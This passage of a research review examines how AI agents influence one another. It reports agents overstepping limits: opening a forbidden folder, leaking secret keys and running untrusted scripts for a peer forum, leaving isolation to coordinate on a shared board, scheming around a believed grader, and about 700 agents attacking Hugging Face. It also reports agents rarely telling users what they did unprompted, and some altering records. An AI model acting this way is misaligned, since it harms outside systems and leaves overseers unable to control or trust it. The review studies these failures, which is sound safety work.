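| A comparison of the cost of three blocked tickets with that of a brief look | 9% |
| A request to return an earlier favour | 17% |
| One teammate's reversal | 48% |
| *Main experiment* | |
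| No reversals | 44% |
| Four reversals | 74% |
| Eight reversals | 98% |

In a reversal, a teammate first posts that it agrees with the rule and later reports that it has reconsidered and opened the file. It gives no reason and asks for nothing. Laurmaa suggests that this change looks like new information, whereas an agent can easily recognise open persuasion as pressure. When a teammate argued with the agent, it replied that the rule was "categorical".

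The test doesn't isolate that explanation, because the reversing teammates, unlike the arguing ones, had endorsed the rule beforehand and also put no pressure on the agent. A test with teammates who calmly reported opening the folder from the start, without ever having supported the ban, would show which difference matters. Reports of rule-breaking are evidently not enough on their own to raise violations, since violations fell even though the arguing teammates also claimed that several of them had read the file.

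The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one reversal and never named a teammate as a reason. In about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. An investigator who read only this agent's log would miss the teammates' influence, which appears when one compares hundreds of runs. The missing explanations don't show that the agent was hiding this influence, and Laurmaa doesn't describe asking it afterwards.

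The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Check Point sells software that monitors and blocks agents' actions, and the article ends by recommending it. The researchers tested only one model, which Laurmaa describes only as a "leading frontier model". They also tuned the scenario until the agent broke the rule in roughly half of runs, because influence is easiest to see in an undecided agent. Eight reversals might have much less effect on a rule that the agent almost never breaks.

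### Help in exchange for a secret

Check Point's agent resisted open requests, but some agents in a test by the software company AE Studio did not. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access key secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution. To join, an agent had to post its key and run an installation script from an untrusted source.

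In 181 trials with this forum, the agents posted the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. This comparison shows the effect of peers only if the ordinary forum made the same demands; otherwise, the difference may come largely from the agents being asked. A web page with the same offer and no agents behind it would be a better control.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists nine, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those two have no complete score. The overall rate of 15% therefore depends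 on which models AE Studio included and is a poor estimate for any one of them. The differences between models may also explain the contrast with Check Point's result, if Check Point's unnamed model resembles the ones that refused.

Pressure from outside the forum made agents more likely to run the script. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% without the threat. In another 49 runs, where the instructions didn't mention the forum, 80% of the agents still opened it and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

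AE Studio also asked the agents about their conduct, which Laurmaa's account doesn't mention. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their user unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals must include trials beyond the 181, because 15% and 24% of 181 are only about 27 and 43. An owner can therefore learn much of what an agent's report omits by asking it directly, at least about its actions. Neither test shows whether an agent could also identify the peer that influenced it, which is a harder question.

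### Three explanations of over-trust

One explanation is that agents rationally treat their peers' answers as evidence. Suppose a judge and its five peers are equally reliable and err independently, and the judge counts its own first answer as a sixth vote. If the judge starts with the right answer, the vote is four to two for that answer with two adversaries, tied with three, and four to two against it with four. A rational judge would therefore keep its answer against two adversaries, be undecided against three and switch against four, which is close to the pattern in Ko and colleagues' results.

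Giving in to a majority is therefore not irrational in itself. The judge's mistake is to assume that its peers are honest and independent. A small suspicion would be enough to protect it. Suppose that the judge and each honest peer are right 97% of the time, all five peers contradict the judge, and q is the probability that someone has planted all five. The chance that the judge has slipped and five honest peers are right is

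(1 − q) × 0.03 × 0.97⁵ = 0.026 × (1 − q)

and the chance that the judge is right and the peers are planted is 0.97 × q. The two are equal when q is about 2.6%. Above that, the judge should keep its own answer. Ko and colleagues' prompts gave it no reason to suspect anyone, and a firm could change that with a sentence.

Rational use of evidence might also explain the reversals in Check Point's test. The board apparently carried an unverified message that the ban was over, and such a message is more believable when eight teammates abandon a rule they had supported. But this explanation can't account for persona effects, because a label such as "woman" or "man" isn't evidence about whether a physics answer is correct. It also fits badly with an experiment from Waterloo that AlphaSignal's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* describes. With two simulated auditors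 in its prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct derivation in its reasoning and then gave the auditors' wrong answer in 74% of trials on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. If the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its view, the peers changed its reported answer without changing its conclusion.

Trained agreeableness would explain that result better. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model may learn to agree with whoever is in the conversation. The greater compliance of low-ranking agents also supports this explanation. In Check Point's test, however, the model opened the folder less often when teammates insisted or asked for a favour, which is the opposite of what we would expect from an agreeable model. Agreeableness could still be part of the explanation if models learn to go along with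 what a group does but resist direct pressure.

The remaining explanation is that the agent fails to tell data from instructions, since it reads both as one sequence of text. AE Studio's results fit this explanation, because some agents obeyed a demand on a forum over an explicit instruction from their owner. Check Point's results don't fit it, because the most effective messages contained no instruction and those that urged the agent on backfired. Such confusion also isn't needed to explain the behavior of the judge in Ko and colleagues' study, since its real instructions told it to rely on its peers.

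Both tests of rule-breaking also involve the agent's goal of finishing its task, which has little to do with trust. Check Point's agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate had done so, and AE Studio's threat of replacement raised compliance although it came from the researchers, not the forum. In such cases, peers may give the agent an opportunity or an excuse to break a rule more than they change what it believes.

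An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving a model the same argument for a wrong answer in different contexts. The model would first answer the question privately, then read the argument. The researchers would vary whether the source had a good record or one no better than guessing, whether the text came from a colleague who would see the model's reply or from an anonymous file, and whether it was worded as a claim that the wrong answer was right or as an order to give that answer.

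| Condition | Rational use of evidence | Trained agreeableness | Confusing data with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague with a good record states that B is right | Model often switches | Model often switches | Model switches less than when ordered |
| A colleague no better than guessing states that B is right | Model keeps its answer | Model often switches | Model switches less than when ordered |
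| An anonymous file, no better than guessing, states that B is right | Model keeps its answer | Model mostly keeps its answer | Model switches less than when ordered |
| The same file orders the reader to answer B | Model keeps its answer | Model mostly keeps its answer | Model often switches |

The test would need a condition in which the model answers each question twice without reading anything new in between, since models sometimes change their answers anyway. It would also need several models, because GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved so differently. A single model may well show a mix of the tendencies. With 1,000 questions in each condition, a difference of more than about four percentage points between two conditions would be unlikely to arise by chance.

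Check Point's scenario would allow a similar test of conduct. Researchers could truthfully tell the agent that a script had written every update on the board, so that a reversal carried no information about the folder. If eight reversals still raised violations far above the baseline, rational use of evidence could not be the main reason for the increase.

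## Experiments on shared context and shared bias

A planted agent has to argue against peers that have read the evidence independently. But if every agent reads the same slanted brief, or all the agents lean the same way because they run on the same model, there may be no peer to object. Several experiments, most of them from 2026, test whether discussion corrects or worsens such slants.

### Whether debate removes a false premise

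Suppose B's brochure falsely states that B has never missed a delivery, and some of the supplier agents read it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar problem in groups of three agents, none of them deceptive. One, two or all three received a passage that pointed to a wrong answer, presented simply as extra information. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions covered everyday reasoning, moral judgment and general knowledge.

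The false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and task. Filler text, a Wikipedia extract or a false passage about a different question lowered it by at most 6 points, except in one case where it fell by 19. Rewriting the falsehood as propaganda, rumour or satire made little difference. The harm therefore came mainly from false content about the question itself, not from distraction or tone.

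Becker and colleagues measured what debate adds by comparing each debate with a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of misinformed agents. This comparison controls for the fact that a group with one misinformed member can look robust simply because the other two outvote it. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was 7 to 12 points worse on the moral questions. With two or three, debate was up to 24 points better for GLM and GPT-OSS when the agents voted at the end. Llama's results were mixed.

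Debate reduced the effect of a shared false premise but never eliminated it. When all three agents had read the passage, the debate still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. Some of the recovery may come from extra reasoning rather than the exchange of views, because a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and the vote used fewer than 5,000.

The misinformed agent had more influence overall because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last, not because it was unusually persuasive. An uninformed agent that disagreed with it after the first turn was less likely to switch answers than one that disagreed with another uninformed agent. Becker and colleagues report that groups adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and 0–17% when it spoke first. Their consensus rule took the last speaker's answer as the group's,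 so a system's owner could remove much of this effect by changing the rule.

True information spread better than false information on the everyday reasoning questions. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on the general knowledge questions, and there was none for GLM.

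When all three agents had read the false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When the passage was true, the warning caused no significant loss of accuracy under voting. An additional agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

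These figures are for unusually effective misinformation. The debates used only passages that two other language models had judged to support the wrong answer. These made up between a quarter and a half of the passages written. On two of the three tasks, they did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the excluded passages.

Retrieved documents usually mix true and false passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as the share of false passages rose, and that models often abandoned previously correct answers. The evidence covers only two models and a small set of questions.

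### Slanted evidence and slanted presentation

In the workshop paper *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) put false sources into a retrieval system and instructed its language model to present whatever it found in a slanted way. People and AI agents then used the system to make decisions with a known right answer. The manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. The experiment combined false sources with slanted presentation, so it can't show how much either would lower accuracy alone.

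After receiving new evidence, agents corrected their first decision in 93% of cases and people in 40%. Agents were worse at recognising manipulation, with a false-positive rate of 48% compared with 30% for people. A firm would therefore do better to give its agents a second source than to ask them whether the first looks suspicious. But agents that change their decisions so readily might also abandon a correct one if the second source were false.

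The agents in this test decided alone, but the same slant could reduce accuracy more in a group that votes. Suppose it lowers the accuracy of each of five supplier agents by 28 points, from 80% to 52%. If the agents still err independently, the majority's accuracy falls by more than 40 points, from 94.2% to 53.7%. The benefit of voting depends on how far each agent's accuracy exceeds chance, and a shared slant narrows that gap for every agent.

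A brief can also be slanted without containing anything false. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested how leading models responded to default options, suggestions and highlighted information in a task designed for people. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that such changes moved models' choices more than people's. Choi, Ali and colleagues found that people were influenced more than models, possibly because false evidence and a convenient default are different kinds of influence. Neither result shows that agents are generally easier or harder to mislead than people. In a group, if an orchestrator lists supplier B as the default, every agent that reads the list may be biased towards B.

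### Work passed on from an earlier group

Shared context often consists of earlier work, such as last year's supplier report. Even when it is accurate, it can cause anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one sees. Vigraham (2026) tested this in *When Context Hurts* on ten software design tasks, using teams of five agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents worked separately and then combined their results. Some teams received material from an earlier team, some an unrelated document and some nothing.

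Vigraham measured the share of known design choices that each team discussed. On most tasks, teams with no extra material discussed between a quarter and a half of these choices. The exception was the rate limiter, a program that caps how many requests a user can send. On that task, these teams went straight to the standard solution and discussed only 3% of the choices.

| What the team received | Rate limiter | Kubernetes operator |
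|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 48% |
| Earlier team's rejected options | 70% | 43% |
| Earlier team's full discussion | 59% | 26% |
| Earlier team's finished code | 37% | 33% |
| Unrelated document | 39% | 47% |

(A Kubernetes operator is a program that manages other software across a group of computers.) The same material widened the agents' search on one task and narrowed it on the other. Vigraham attributes the difference to what the agents would have done without the material. If they would all have chosen the default solution, almost any interruption makes them consider alternatives. If they would have explored anyway, a previous team's discussion draws them towards the options it covered.

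Across the ten tasks, teams that explored less without help gained more from the most helpful material, with a correlation of −0.82. But nearly all of that correlation comes from the rate limiter task, and across the other nine it is only about −0.23. Six of the seven statistically significant improvements were also on the rate limiter, while all eleven significant losses were on other tasks. So the evidence that earlier work can narrow a search is broader than the evidence that it can widen one.

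The pattern also disappeared when Vigraham made agents converge by instructing them to follow a particular design. The instruction cut the share of choices discussed on a task-scheduling problem from 28% to 11%, and none of the added material reversed much of that drop. Across eight versions of two tasks, the correlation was −0.07. Apparently, reading about alternatives can lead an agent to abandon a habit from training but not an explicit instruction.

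The study measures the breadth of discussion, not the quality of the resulting design, and the same model did the work and scored it. Its most useful practical finding is that a full transcript significantly reduced breadth on five tasks, while a list of rejected options did not significantly reduce it on any. A firm that wants to pass on last year's supplier decision could start with the suppliers it rejected and its reasons.

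### A biased minority and the model's own leaning

Some of the apparent influence of biased sources may be a leaning the agents already had. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran discussions among 50 agents built on Llama 3.2, each of which read every other agent's opinion and reasons. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Up to ten biased agents stayed at 2 but wrote new arguments each round. The others started between −1 and 1 and could move by one step per round for ten rounds. The table shows the average distance these neutral agents moved towards the biased position.

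| Biased agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration rules | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

With ten biased agents, a fifth of the group, the neutral agents moved almost all the way to the extreme on three subjects, but on those subjects they moved by about 0.7 even when no biased agent was present. On climate action, two biased agents produced a smaller shift than none, which gives an idea of the random variation. Because the biased agents always argued in the direction of the drift, the experiment can't show whether they could have moved the group the other way.

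Berjawi and colleagues also report that the agents moved further than the Friedkin-Johnsen equation predicts. Their prediction gave each neutral agent's first opinion a weight of 0.5, which they did not fit to the agents' behaviour. Probine and colleagues never found a weight above 0.04 in their experiments. With a weight of 0.04, the equation predicts a shift of about 1.55 after ten rounds with ten biased agents, close to the observed values. The agents may therefore have moved further than predicted because their first opinions had less influence than Berjawi and colleagues assumed, not because the biased agents' language was especially persuasive.

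Berjawi and colleagues also argue that language converged more completely than opinions. As the number of biased agents rose, the neutral agents' reasons became more similar to the biased agents' reasons. However, text similarity and opinion shift are measured on different scales, and by the time similarity rose substantially, with four to six biased agents, opinions had already moved a long way on most subjects. The finding still suggests caution about judging agreement from text alone, since agents may use the same phrases while holding different positions.

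### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

A group can also settle on a biased answer when no agent or document pushes it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains this with a spin model, a physics model of how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours. Each agent chooses between two answers, here +1 for supplier B and −1 for supplier A. The average of these choices, m, is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone chooses B.

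Three quantities determine how agents choose in the next round. Their bias, h, is the leaning they would have without peers. Their conformity, c, is the strength of each peer's influence, which the model multiplies by the number of peers an agent reads, z. The noise, T, is the amount of chance in their answers. For a language model, T corresponds to the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. The expected average in the next round is

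m(t+1) = tanh[(c z m(t) + h) / T]

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. While the group is nearly balanced, each round therefore multiplies the imbalance by about cz/T and adds the bias again. The imbalance stops growing while it is still small if cz/T is below 1, but keeps growing until most of the group agrees if cz/T is above 1.

Suppose h/T is 0.05, so that an agent on its own chooses B 52.5% of the time. If cz/T, the strength of the agents' conformity relative to the noise, is 0.5, the group settles at 55% for B. If cz/T is 1.5, a group with the same individual leaning passes 90% after six rounds of discussion and settles at 94%.

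In a very large group this change is abrupt, as when a cooling metal becomes magnetic. In the groups of 3 to 10 agents typical of debates, chance has more effect on the early rounds, so the change is gradual, which Okawa calls a crossover. In the model, raising the temperature, making agents less conformist or letting each agent read fewer peers can keep a group below the crossover.

Okawa tested the equation with 11 language models on choices with no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or assigning sets of office tasks to Jane or John. A setting in the models' software made one answer slightly more likely. As the equation predicts, even a weak bias produced near-unanimous groups at low temperatures but not at high ones.

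A low temperature also makes an isolated agent more predictable, so this result alone doesn't show that the agents influenced each other. With h = 0.05 and no peers, an agent chooses B 52.5% of the time at T = 1, 73% at T = 0.1 and 99% at T = 0.02. Better evidence is the change over time in two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging other models' answers. At low temperature, agents went from a moderate leaning in the first round to a biased consensus within one or two more rounds. The investors concentrated on American shares, and GPT-3.5 judges favoured GPT-3.5's answers. In both tasks the groups also performed worse at low temperatures.

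Okawa's estimates give another reason for caution. When Okawa fitted the equation to the gender task, the GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they tended to move away from their peers. Under the equation, such agents can't amplify a bias, yet GPT-4.1 Nano produced some of the clearest examples of biased consensus. Temperature may explain part of that agreement without any conformity.

### Mixing models as a remedy

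The spin model predicts that agents with different leanings or levels of conformity will be harder to tip into a biased consensus. Okawa tested this with groups of three agents, using GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. As Okawa varied the added bias, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups that used a single model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that mixed models. The most one-sided split was therefore about 85 to 15 in single-model groups and 75 to 25 in mixed groups.

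Okawa estimated each model's bias and conformity from the single-model groups and used them to predict the mixed groups' behaviour. The predictions were close, which supports the equation more strongly than fitting it to data already collected would. Mixing sampling temperatures within a group of identical models also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks.

Mixing models helps most when their biases differ and offers little protection against a bias they share. Measurements of correlated errors in voting show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If all three models are biased toward the better-known supplier, a mixed group will be too. A firm could easily check for a shared bias by asking each model the same question alone, many times, with the suppliers' names swapped.

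### What changes as the group grows

Testing each model alone may miss a bias that develops during interaction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues with new pairs until the group settles on a word or time runs out.

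Running thousands of language models for thousands of rounds would cost too much, so Flint and colleagues first measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history. Two words and a memory of five encounters give 1,365 histories. The researchers then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size, and checked that smaller simulations agreed with groups of real language models. Every agent in a group used the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B.

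In groups of 24, interaction amplified some preferences, so that a word agents slightly preferred at first won far more often than that preference would suggest. It created others, so that agents with no preference between "White" and "African" usually settled on "African". It also reversed some, so that agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" mostly ended on "gay". Testing agents individually would not have predicted which word a group would settle on. The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his".

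A reversal is possible because an agent can favour one word in its first choice and another in later choices. Suppose an agent picks A 55% of the time when it has no history, but picks B 60% of the time after one match and one mismatch. Most agents soon have a mixed history, so B spreads even though every agent initially prefers A slightly. In the standard version of this game, agents have a fixed preference, which interaction can only amplify.

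Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", 60% of runs ended on "African" in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, where the outcome depends on the agents' average response to past encounters. The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

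Group size could also change the direction of the bias. Llama agents preferred "straight" on their own, and groups reversed that preference only when they had at least six members. A system tested with three agents may therefore show a different bias when it runs with thirty.

The game differs from a supplier decision because it directly rewards agents for matching each other and has no right answer, so agents have no evidence that could correct a shared bias. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Interaction still created biases that grew with group size, but the researchers did not establish whether reversals also occur.

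### When a group weakens a bias

A pipeline can weaken a bias if one part of it does not share that bias. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on predictions of which students would pass or fail a course. They secretly instructed some agents to favour female or male students in borderline cases, then measured the effect with a number they call Favor Bias Strength:

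FBS = (fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's)

Both changes are relative to a run without the instruction. If a system predicts failure for 30% of women and 30% of men in that run, and for 20% and 35% after an instruction to favour women, FBS is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. An FBS of zero means the instruction made no overall difference to the gap. The system may still be unfair, because any bias in the clean run is part of the baseline.

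Wu and colleagues compared a single predicting agent with two pipelines. In the shorter one, another agent first summarised patterns in the data for the predictor. The longer one added a conventional statistical model, trained on past students, and a judge. The system used the statistical model's figure if that model and the predictor agreed on pass or fail; otherwise, the judge decided. The table shows FBS on the mathematics course when every language-model agent was instructed to favour women.

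| Model | One agent | Summary and prediction | With statistical model and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise amplification, in which several biased agents can shift the result by more than the sum of their separate effects. This happened with Gemini in the longer pipeline. Biasing the summariser, predictor or judge alone had effects of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.01, which sum to 0.19, while biasing all three had an effect of 0.37. The combined effect for GPT-5.4 also exceeded the sum, but only by about the margin of uncertainty. For the other three models, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

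The longer pipeline reduced the effect for four of the five models compared with a single biased agent, although the reduction for Gemini was small. The statistical model provided much of this protection because it never received the instruction. A biased predictor could create a disagreement, but its bias affected the result only if the judge resolved that disagreement in its favour. When the judge was biased too, this protection failed for Gemini. Small differences between the figures mean little because they come from about 80 test students.

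The instruction also worked better when it matched a pattern in the data. According to Wu and colleagues, a single agent was easier to bias towards women in the mathematics data, where women passed more often, and towards men in the Portuguese data, where men passed more often. This suggests that an attacker would be more likely to succeed when arguing for whichever supplier the records already favour.

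Groups dampen a bias when some members have different evidence or leanings and the decision procedure lets those differences affect the outcome. They tend to amplify a bias when every member shares it, answers with little randomness and treats its peers' agreement as a reason to agree. A checkable right answer limits amplification, but a shared falsehood still did harm in Becker and colleagues' debates.

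When every agent reads the same relevant falsehood and has nothing to check it against, the group will usually repeat much of the error. The broader rule that a group inherits the bias of its most influential context has less support and does not hold in general. Flint and colleagues' agents reversed their initial leaning without any slanted document, and Berjawi and colleagues' neutral agents drifted on three subjects with no biased peer. In Wu and colleagues' longer pipeline, a biased summary reached the predictor and the judge but usually changed few final decisions. The broader rule is also circular if one identifies the most influential context only after seeing which way the group went.

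## What has been observed in large groups of running agents

In most experiments so far, researchers built a small group of agents and decided which agents could read which others' output. In July 2026, a much larger group formed unplanned while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. OpenAI meant to keep each agent isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. They broke the rules of the test, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

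Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

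No agent in this group had been planted, and all of them were trying to get a passing score. The incident is therefore evidence of how far an ordinary agent's mistake or plan can spread, but it provides little evidence about how well a group resists a hostile agent. The agents were also an unusual sample. An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks are impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents that found the board were mostly ones that got stuck on such tasks and looked for another way to pass.

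### A belief that no agent could test

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The published paper about the test led the agents on the board to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't solved the task in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader.

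About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founding agent gave it a file of notes and said in a message that the grader was strict about how agents reached their answers. The new agent accepted this and began organising hundreds of agents to get around the supposed check. This work made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began on 11 July.

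The newcomer also relied on its predecessor in other ways. For example, it reasoned that it didn't need to inspect one piece of software because, according to the notes, someone already had. The last agents in the supplier pipeline rely on the first agent in the same way when they trust its summary of the bids.

The mistake lasted partly because an agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it never learned its score and couldn't tell the others. Agents on the board dealt better with claims they could check. When their software environments began to restart without explanation, an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The theory lost support after other agents reported restarts that had happened with little memory in use. Another agent proposed a pattern and predicted when the next restarts would come. When the prediction failed, its peers quickly rejected the pattern.

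### How far one coordinator's orders travelled

The newcomer became a central coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received a task that traced back to the newcomer. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. Even 15% would be about 180 of the 1,200 agents.

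The fact that an agent received an order doesn't prove that the order changed what it did. Many agents were already working on the same projects, and the coordinator itself complained of duplicated effort. The history of one project is better evidence that orders had an effect. An agent had proposed a risky test to learn about the grading, to be done at the very end of a run, when the agent doing it could no longer benefit. Several agents tried it on 9 July, and then interest largely died out. Interest revived when the coordinator made the project a priority and appointed a series of agents to lead it. Those agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left.

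Recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to delay it. A recruiter replied that the agent's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent wrote that it should go ahead out of fairness, and it apparently did. In the Check Point experiment that this incident prompted, however, open pressure made the tested agent less likely to break a rule.

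The mistaken belief about grading may explain why the pressure worked. The recruiter argued that the imagined grader would fail the agent whatever it did. An agent that knew there was no such check would have had a score to protect, and so a reason to refuse.

The same coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founding agent had suggested looking there for information, but a different agent made the first breakthrough, and others took over the coordination. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, but this was not a good test of how much the group depended on its coordinators, because other agents had stopped too.

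### Joining, declining and trusting a signature

Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent reported a breakthrough and another reproduced it, participation climbed quickly, and over 90% of the 533 agents active at that stage joined.

This resembles a cascade, except that the agents had evidence beyond their peers' choices. Reproduced results were evidence that the work might be useful but not that it was allowed, and the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues attribute the agents' participation to a belief that the attack would help the board's research and to a general inclination to help their peers.

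Some agents also seem to have followed the group's own conventions instead of the owner's rules. Agents on the board could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. One agent that had gained access to an outside computing service concluded that it was allowed to use it because the board hadn't prohibited this. Another announced a proposal, gave its peers about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. It took their silence as support, unlike agents in the cascade models, which infer support from earlier adoptions.

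At most about 50 of the 533 agents stayed out. Some may have refused on principle, while others may have been busy with their own tasks or reached the end of their runs, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Agents also turned down particular risks without leaving the group. The agent that had proposed the risky end-of-run test prepared one itself, then dropped it minutes before submitting because it judged the danger to its own score too great. The same agent might well have helped with something that put its score at less risk.

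Agents had no reliable way to tell who was giving them orders, because anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents responded by signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

At least one agent considered verifying a message's signature, decided that the message looked as if it came from the right agent, and acted on it without checking the signature. It then told the board that it had acted on signed authority. Other agents reading this could easily have assumed that someone had verified the signature.

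### One agent's influence or many similar agents

About 95% of the agents ran on a single unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar instructions, often worked on the same problem, and could read the same paper about the test. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Many could therefore have reached the same conclusion without hearing it from another agent.

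Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and the founding agent did not know about it. So a group would probably have formed without that agent, though perhaps a smaller one.

Personal mailboxes spread through both reinvention and copying. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody left a message there. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own. Its version caught on, and a later agent wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. A chart of mailboxes over time wouldn't show which were reinvented and which were copied. The agents couldn't always tell either. The agent that started the convention concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own posts had inspired them.

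Most plausibly, the agents' similarity made them ready to cooperate, while a few individuals influenced what they worked on. The coordinator's revival of a stalled project is hard to explain by similarity alone. The belief about the grader is harder to attribute, because any agent could have taken it from the paper.

The existing transcripts could help settle this. Researchers could count how many agents wrote down the belief before they first read the board. They could also compare the agents on the board with agents that had the same impossible task but never found it. If, say, 90% of the first group and 60% of the second held the belief, reading the board could account for up to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap might come from other differences between the two groups.

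A more convincing test would be to restart the newcomer many times from just before it read its predecessor's messages, and delete the claim about the grader in half of the runs. If the newcomer organised the same projects without the claim, the claim had little effect. The investigators couldn't run this test because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

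The incident has no control group. The order of events is the main evidence of who influenced whom, but individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times. These may be too imprecise to show who had an idea first, because two agents might have the same idea only minutes apart. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part, and agents had altered some of the records in about 7% of them.

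AI agents also did much of the analysis, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and three people couldn't read them all. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about one in twenty of the agents under investigation. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was, which is a reason for particular caution about the coordinator's apparent reach.

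### Eighty agents in eight virtual worlds

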